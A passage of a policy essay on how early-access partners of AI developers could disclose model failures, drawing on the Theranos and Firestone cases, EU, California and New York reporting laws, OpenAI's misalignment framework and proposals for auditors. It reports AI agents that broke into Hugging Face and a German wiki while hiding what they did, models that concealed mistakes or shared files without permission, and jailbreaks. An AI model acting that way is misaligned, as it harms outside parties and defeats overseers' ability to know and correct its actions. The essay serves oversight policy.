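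Walgreens went ahead with Theranos because it feared that Theranos would sign with a competitor. MedCity News (2016) reports that Walgreens executives had doubts before the company invested at least $50 million in 2013, and that Holmes and her scientists had not answered their questions adequately. Greg Wasson, then the chief executive, was also eager for new sales before Walgreens completed a merger, according to Fortune (2016). Walgreens later offered the tests at 41 centres in California and Arizona, according to BioPharma Dive.

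Customers at those centres did not know about Hunter's doubts. They saw a trusted pharmacy offering the tests and could reasonably assume that it had checked them. Walgreens was therefore endorsing the tests by selling them, whatever its executives thought in private.

In October 2015 the Journal reported that Theranos's technology had serious problems. Walgreens stopped opening new centres but kept the existing ones going. On 28 January 2016 it suspended testing at Theranos's laboratory in Newark, California, after federal inspectors found that practices there put patients in "immediate jeopardy", according to Reuters' *Walgreens threatens to pull out of Theranos partnership* (2016). Walgreens had still been able to hope for a profit from Theranos, but now every test it sold could bring a lawsuit, and it had reason to present itself as another victim.

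Walgreens still took months to end its partnership with Theranos. Wahba (2016) cites a report that Theranos saw little legal basis for ending the contract, since it had sent the inspectors a plan for improvement. PYMNTS's *The Innovation Lessons Behind Walgreens’ Breakup With Theranos* suggests that Walgreens was also "hoping against hope" that the reports were false. Walgreens ended the partnership in June 2016 and sued Theranos that November for $140 million, alleging breach of contract.

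By the time Walgreens made its accusations in court, newspapers and regulators had already told patients most of what they needed to know. The accusations also served Walgreens, which wanted its money back. Hunter's private warning several years earlier would have been far more useful to the public.

Like Walgreens, AI partners have reason to fear a rival, because an integrator that delays a product over a doubtful model may see a competitor launch with the same model that day. Cloud partners that invest in developers also have a financial stake, as Walgreens did in Theranos. But an AI partner is usually better placed to check the product. Walgreens depended on Theranos to hand over a machine, while an integrator with early access can run its own tasks on the model and its predecessor. The integrator therefore has less excuse for going ahead without resolving its doubts. Theranos patients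 also had federal inspectors who could enter the laboratory, while users of an unreleased AI model generally have no equivalent.

### Ford, Firestone and the TREAD Act

Ford knew more about its supplier's product than Walgreens knew about its own supplier's, and it acted on that knowledge in other countries before it did so in the United States. In the 1990s Ford sold the Explorer, a large sport utility vehicle, with Firestone tyres. The tread on some of these tyres peeled away at speed, and the vehicle could roll over. American regulators eventually linked the failures to more than 200 deaths.

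In August 1999 Ford began replacing Firestone tyres free of charge in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries, and in 2000 it did the same in Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela. Ford did not tell the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, because no law required it to report a safety campaign abroad. According to an internal Ford memo of March 1999, Firestone's lawyers worried that a programme in the Gulf might oblige the companies to notify the American authorities, because Firestone sold the same product in the United States.

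Ford and Firestone shared an interest in keeping the matter quiet, as Microsoft and OpenAI did over Bing in 2023. A warning about the tyres would also have been a warning about Ford's most profitable kind of vehicle. But Ford gave away thousands of new tyres abroad, which revealed more than anything it said, because a company wouldn't do that unless it thought something might be wrong with the old ones. An American driver who had heard about the programme would have had good reason to ask for new tyres too.

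Ford later argued that the conditions abroad were different and that it had not known of a wider defect. This was partly plausible because Firestone, not Ford, gave the warranty on the tyres, so customers' claims went to Firestone and Ford did not see the overall pattern. An integrator likewise does not see the overall pattern of a rare model fault.

A Houston television station reported on the accidents in February 2000, and the regulator opened an investigation in May. Ford obtained Firestone's claims data in late July, and Firestone announced a recall of about 6.5 million tyres on 9 August. By then, Ford could no longer protect the Explorer by staying silent, but it might be able to by blaming the tyres. Ford's chief executive, Jacques Nasser, told Congress in September that the problem was the tyre, not the vehicle.

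His evidence was that Explorers on Goodyear tyres had far fewer such failures, a comparison in which only the tyres differed. In 2001 Firestone responded by comparing vehicles on its own tyres, which failed more often on the Explorer than on the Ranger, a Ford pickup. Each company published the comparison that suited it, and only after the two had fallen out. The public learned more from their quarrel than from their years of cooperation, but still needed the regulator to judge between them. The regulator found defects in further Firestone tyres and declined to open a defect investigation into the Explorer.

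Ford's statements after August 2000 were therefore useful but no longer against its interest, so readers had to treat them more like statements from a rival. The same would apply to an integrator that blamed an AI model after its own product had failed in public.

On 1 November 2000, less than three months after the recall, President Clinton signed the TREAD Act (Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability and Documentation). Makers of vehicles and tyres must now tell the US regulator when they run a recall or other safety campaign abroad on a product identical or very similar to one they sell in the United States. They must also send it regular figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. Congress added criminal penalties for people who deliberately mislead the regulator about defects that kill or seriously injure.

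The Act requires a company to report the foreign campaigns it has carried out, whatever it is willing to admit. Ford would have had to report the Gulf programme in 1999 even if it believed that American tyres were safe.

An integrator is like Ford, while a launch customer that uses the model only for its own work is more like a car-rental firm that notices its tyres wearing badly. The Act does not require the rental firm to report this, and current AI laws likewise place reporting duties mainly on developers.

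## Rules that could bring more failures out

From December 2027, a European company in the car-rental firm's position will have to report some failures of the AI systems it uses. The EU's AI Act calls such a company a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the system's provider (usually the company that sells it), then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Even before anyone is harmed, a deployer must report a system and stop using it if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed.

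The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duty until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Integrators are usually providers, because a company that sells an AI product under its own name is the provider of that product, even if another company trained the model inside it. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must notify the authorities of serious incidents, according to a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. If a deployer can't reach the provider, for example because it hasn't answered within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer, according to the law firm Freshfields. Neither article would probably apply to the contract-review company in the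 earlier example, because software that helps private lawyers read contracts is unlikely to count as high-risk.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers that accept the voluntary code of practice on how to do this must report when an incident began and ended and what harm resulted, and the commitment applies throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should include early access, but the duty to report belongs to the developer, even if a partner saw the incident first.

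Since August 2026, Article 89(2) has given integrators the right to complain to the AI Office that the developer of a general-purpose model has broken the Act. An invented contract clause is not in itself a breach, so the contract-review company would have to show something more, for instance that the developer had failed to report a serious incident. But usually only the developer and the AI Office know what the developer reported.

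The Act may not cover early access, because it largely exempts testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. A developer could argue that a preview for a few customers is still testing, but a regulator could reply that customers who do real work with the model are already using it.

### California's open channel

California requires developers to report certain AI incidents and lets the public report them voluntarily. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Companies that use the model can presumably report incidents as members of the public.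 The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Few of the failures that partners see would qualify. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, leads to actual harm;
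- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Bing's threats in 2023 and the invented menu item fall well short of this threshold. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done, but OpenAI could argue that the attack did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Even if the intrusions during Irregular's tests had qualified, Google's seven weeks of silence would not in itself have broken the law, which requires reports to the state, not to the public.

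The public would learn little from the reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without names. If the contract-review company reported an incident in February 2027, the public might see it in January 2028 as part of an anonymous total.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a safety report before or when they "deploy" a new model. Giving the model to another company to use counts as deploying it, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. Harvey's lawyers both use an early model and evaluate it, so a developer has some room to decide when the duty to publish begins. A large developer's report must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to mention what commercial partners found.

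New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places the reporting duty on large developers. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

| Law | A partner's position | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Must report if it uses a high-risk system in its own work | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Must report if it sells a high-risk system built on the model | In practice, the same dates |
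| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Has no duty; the developer must report | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 89(2) | May complain if it builds products on the model | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | May report as a member of the public | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Has no duty; the developer must report | 1 January 2027 |

### OpenAI's reporting process leaves customers out

Companies can also set their own reporting rules. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of models misbehaving, including cases where models had concealed mistakes and shared files without permission. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any OpenAI employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams. The teams investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the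 company, and consider whether to make it public.

Descriptions of the framework include no equivalent step for customers. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes it as a process to "internally report" safety issues. A partner that caught a model hiding its mistakes would apparently have to persuade an OpenAI employee to flag the case. That may be easy for Microsoft, which works with OpenAI every day, but harder for a 20-person company whose only contact is a support address.

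OpenAI also accepts outside reports of security incidents under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, but requires outsiders to share the information "unconditionally". On its face, this prevents a partner from setting a condition such as a publication date. Failures such as an invented clause or a rude chatbot are also not obviously security incidents.

OpenAI can also alert a customer to possible misbehaviour in the customer's own traffic, according to its developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*. The alert may identify the affected request and a category of concern, but it isn't a full investigation report. It could help a company notice a fault that its users missed.

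The timetable is weakest for cases that involve outsiders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve, but it has set no deadline for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says the complex cases are particularly those involving third parties, and would have included the attack on Hugging Face. Some delay is reasonable when a company has to find and warn victims, but without a deadline, a partner or victim has no date to cite when asking OpenAI about publication.

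OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that the six reports were not a complete account, that the oldest case dated from October 2025, and that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. In one of these, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and later explained that it had not considered the activity a security incident. A customer's report could challenge this kind of judgement if customers had a way to take part in the process.

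OpenAI says it wants more objective criteria and plans to develop them with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Business customers would be a sensible addition, since they know which failures cost their users money.

### Microsoft's proposals of October 2026

Four weeks later, on 13 October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for legal reporting duties. He told reporters in Dublin that companies must tell consumers when a security breach exposes their data, and that "the same logic should apply to people harmed by an AI agent" (NDTV, *"Act With Urgency": Microsoft Chief Calls For Effective AI Safety Standards*). He also wanted AI providers to report incidents and to test models more thoroughly before release.

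ECO's *Presidente da Microsoft quer leis para manter IA sob controlo humano* (2026) adds that Smith wanted independent evaluators to check what the most advanced models can do and whether their safeguards work. He proposed "safety brakes" in developers' systems, cloud services and customers' own equipment, as close to the user as possible. He said that someone who fears a kitchen fire shouldn't have to call the electricity company to cut off the power.

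These proposals are partly against Microsoft's interest, because it would have to report incidents involving its own AI products. They could also help its business. Microsoft could sell safety brakes as a cloud service, much as it offered its content filter with Grok 4, and it can afford compliance staff more easily than smaller competitors can.

A duty to inform victims would have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. It would probably not have covered Microsoft's 2022 test in India, in which a chatbot insulted people but did not break into anything. The reports of Smith's remarks also do not include a duty for cloud companies to disclose faults they find in another developer's model. Microsoft could therefore support everything Smith proposed and still keep its red-team reports on Grok 4 private, although independent testing before release might have found the same faults.

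### A safety exception in the contract

A safety exception in early-access contracts would let a partner disclose some failures despite its promise of confidentiality. It could allow the partner to tell a regulator immediately about a failure that might cause serious harm. It could also let the partner tell its own customers about a fault in the service they use, once the developer has had 14 days to respond. If the contract-review company found and reported the invented clauses a week before launch, it could warn its law firms a week after launch and tell them when it had reported the fault.

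The earlier disclosure rule shows how little this would achieve by itself. For the contract-review company, an exception removes the legal cost, but not the lost sales or the risk of losing early access:

| Rule | Disclosure beats silence when the chance of surfacing is |
|---|---|
| No change | Above 45% |
| Safety exception | Above 40% |
| Safety exception and guaranteed access | Above 25% |
| Safety exception and an expected penalty of 5 for silence | Above 15% |

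With these figures, which are invented like those in the original example, a penalty for silence has more effect than permission to speak. An expected penalty of 5 could be a fine of 50 with a 10% chance that a regulator discovers the silence.

A safety exception would give developers less control over the news before a launch, and they might respond by giving previews to fewer companies. The most likely way for the exception to fail is that a developer honours the clause but then leaves the partner out of the next preview without giving a reason. Lawmakers could make the developer prove that it had a reason other than the disclosure, but nobody has a right to early access, and a developer can nearly always say that it wanted a smaller test.

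### Copies for a third party

Most partners would still prefer to report privately, so they could send a copy of each report to a third party, such as a public testing institute. This would add little work, and they would not have to accuse anyone in public.

The third party's main advantage would be seeing reports from many partners, because matching reports from unrelated companies are hard to dismiss as a fluke. In the earlier calculation, a rare fault turned up about six times among some 200 partners. If each occurrence had an even chance of reaching the third party, it would have about an 80% chance of receiving at least two matching reports.

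If only one occurrence in ten reached the third party, that chance would fall to about 12%. The scheme therefore depends on partners noticing faults and writing them down. It would probably fail because partners would report faults in ways that left nothing to copy to the third party. An engineer who now emails a transcript to the developer might describe the fault on a call instead.

The third party would also need money and staff who can read technical reports. It would need secure storage, since a collection of reports on unrepaired faults would be valuable to an attacker. It would also need permission to publish. If it had to keep every report secret, as California's office largely does, the copy would help to check the developer but would not reach users.

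### A count of partner reports in the system card

A developer could publish the number of partner reports without revealing their contents. For example, it could state in its system card that 200 companies had early access and sent 340 reports, that 45 of these concerned false or harmful behaviour, and that it had fixed 38 of the 45 before release. Readers would then know that seven problems remained and could ask about them.

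A count of the early partners who complained would make a partner's silence easier to interpret. The GPT-5.5 system card gave the approximate number of early partners but not this count.

Most developers presumably track such reports already, so the added burden should be small. Other companies already collect similar information. Microsoft, for example, says in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that reported issues inform how it governs its AI.

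A raw count of reports is easy to misread. A developer that chose demanding partners and encouraged them to complain would receive more reports than one that chose uncritical partners, and could look worse as a result. To avoid this, developers might discourage written complaints or classify them as questions of style. A third party that held copies could check the classification, so the two proposals work better together. Even if developers classified complaints honestly, the count would mix common faults with rare ones, because 40 companies might report the same bug.

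### Protection for partners' employees

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, or to a manager who can deal with it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who reports a danger monthly updates on what they have done about it.

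These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who reported a flaw in DALL·E 3, would have had trouble qualifying even if SB 53 had existed in 2023 and covered his workplace, because he tested image generators in his spare time and sexualised pictures are not a catastrophic risk under the law's definition. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, and an ordinary model fault may not break any law.

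EU whistleblower rules go further in one respect, because they protect workers who report a breach they learned about through their job, even if it happened at another organisation. The AI Act extends these rules to breaches of the Act, so an engineer at a European integrator could report a developer's breach with some protection against retaliation by her own employer. But she too would need to suspect a breach, and would usually have to report it through an internal or official channel before going to the press.

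A law written for partners' employees would cover anyone whose company has early access, and any failure that could seriously harm users. It might have a large effect even if most people still kept quiet. In the earlier example of 200 employees who know about a fault, doubling each one's chance of going public from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance that at least one does from about 63% to about 87%. If only 20 people know, the same doubling raises it from about 10% to about 18%.

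Employers would have to defend against some unjustified claims and show partners' confidential information to courts. The protection would be weakest at small integrators. If only four people have used the unreleased model, whoever reports a failure anonymously would soon be identified. A court award several years later wouldn't make up for losing a career in a small industry.

### Auditors whom developers do not choose

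Better rules could improve the evidence from paid evaluators as well as from partners. Auditors in Gujarat became more truthful after researchers changed who chose and paid them and had others repeat their readings, and governments could try something similar with AI evaluators. AI developers would pay into a common fund. A public body would use it to hire an evaluator for each new model, and would assign a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the tests.

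If an evaluator hid one finding in each of five evaluations, there would be about a 67% chance that a second evaluator repeated at least one of the tests that produced those findings. The second evaluator might still miss a fault that appears only occasionally, so it would also need the original transcripts.

The shortage of good testers is the most serious obstacle. Assigning a handful of organisations at random changes little, because each will work with the same developers again and again. The fund would have to pay enough to attract new testers. A developer could also weaken the scheme by giving evaluators only a few days and a restricted version of the model, so the rules would have to cover access as well as payment.

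Embedded evaluators partly solve the access problem. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could compare partners' reports about a model with the draft system card, which no outsider can do today. Partners would not have to speak in public.

Under this arrangement, developers would have to trust outsiders with valuable secrets, and evaluators would work every day beside people whose judgement they are supposed to question. If it fails, though, the reason will probably be limits on what evaluators can publish. METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol let OpenAI block some conclusions. An embedded evaluator under the same terms would know more than METR did but might not be able to say more. An embedded evaluator's terms should let it publish a short statement that it disagrees with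 a system card, even if the evidence has to stay confidential.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which provides for a more conventional external auditor but has no legal force. Smith called such voluntary measures "necessary" but "no longer sufficient" because, in his view, the companies to worry about are the less responsible ones (quoted in The News International, *Microsoft president reveals a surprising gap in AI regulation*).

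An auditor could help if it checked whether the developer had recorded its partners' complaints and dealt with them. Otherwise the audit may confirm only that the developer has a procedure. Microsoft and OpenAI had a procedure through the Deployment Safety Board, but Microsoft bypassed it in India. An auditor who compared the board's records with the list of models in use would have discovered this.

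### Attackers, trivial reports and partners who stop looking

The most serious objection to earlier disclosure is that it could help attackers. If a partner publishes a working jailbreak, thousands of people can copy it before the developer has had time to respond.

In software security, the tested practice is to delay publishing the details of a flaw, usually for 90 days. In 2025, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, added a step. About a week after reporting a flaw to the vendor, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

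The method needs some changes for AI. Developers can rarely repair a model as cleanly as a program, and a new safeguard may stop one wording of a jailbreak but not the next. A 90-day deadline can also be too long. Opus 5 had a successor after about two months, so a warning about it after 90 days would have come after many customers had switched models. A shorter deadline would suit faults that attackers can't exploit, such as inventing a contract clause.

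A second worry is that a duty to report would flood regulators with trivial reports. Companies that fear a fine tend to report everything, and if 200 partners each sent 50 reports, the regulator would receive 10,000. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 42 working weeks to read them. A regulator could afford that, but a serious report could wait months to be read.

A regulator could receive fewer reports by asking for immediate ones only on serious failures and for quarterly totals of the rest, as the TREAD Act does with complaints about cars. The threshold is hard to set. California's is so high that its office may receive almost nothing from partners, while a duty to report every false answer would be absurd. A rule could instead cover any failure serious enough to make a partner delay its product or add a special safeguard. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, because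 the partner would have taken that step anyway.

The third objection, that companies may test less closely if they must report what they find, is harder to answer. Suppose 40 partners test a model closely, and all of them find a serious fault and tell the developer, but only two tell anyone else. A legal duty to report might lead half of them to stop testing so closely, while 16 of the remaining 20 obey the law and report to a regulator. The regulator would hear from 16 companies instead of at most two, but the developer would hear from 20 instead of 40 and might repair fewer faults.

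Article 26 addresses this problem by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs for at least six months. A deployer that chose not to look for faults would still have logs that a regulator could read later. For other early-access models, a law could reduce the liability of partners that report promptly, so that they would be safer finding a fault than ignoring it. Integrators also have to test the models for their own sake. The partners most likely to stop looking are launch customers that wanted early access mainly for the publicity, and they were probably finding few faults already.
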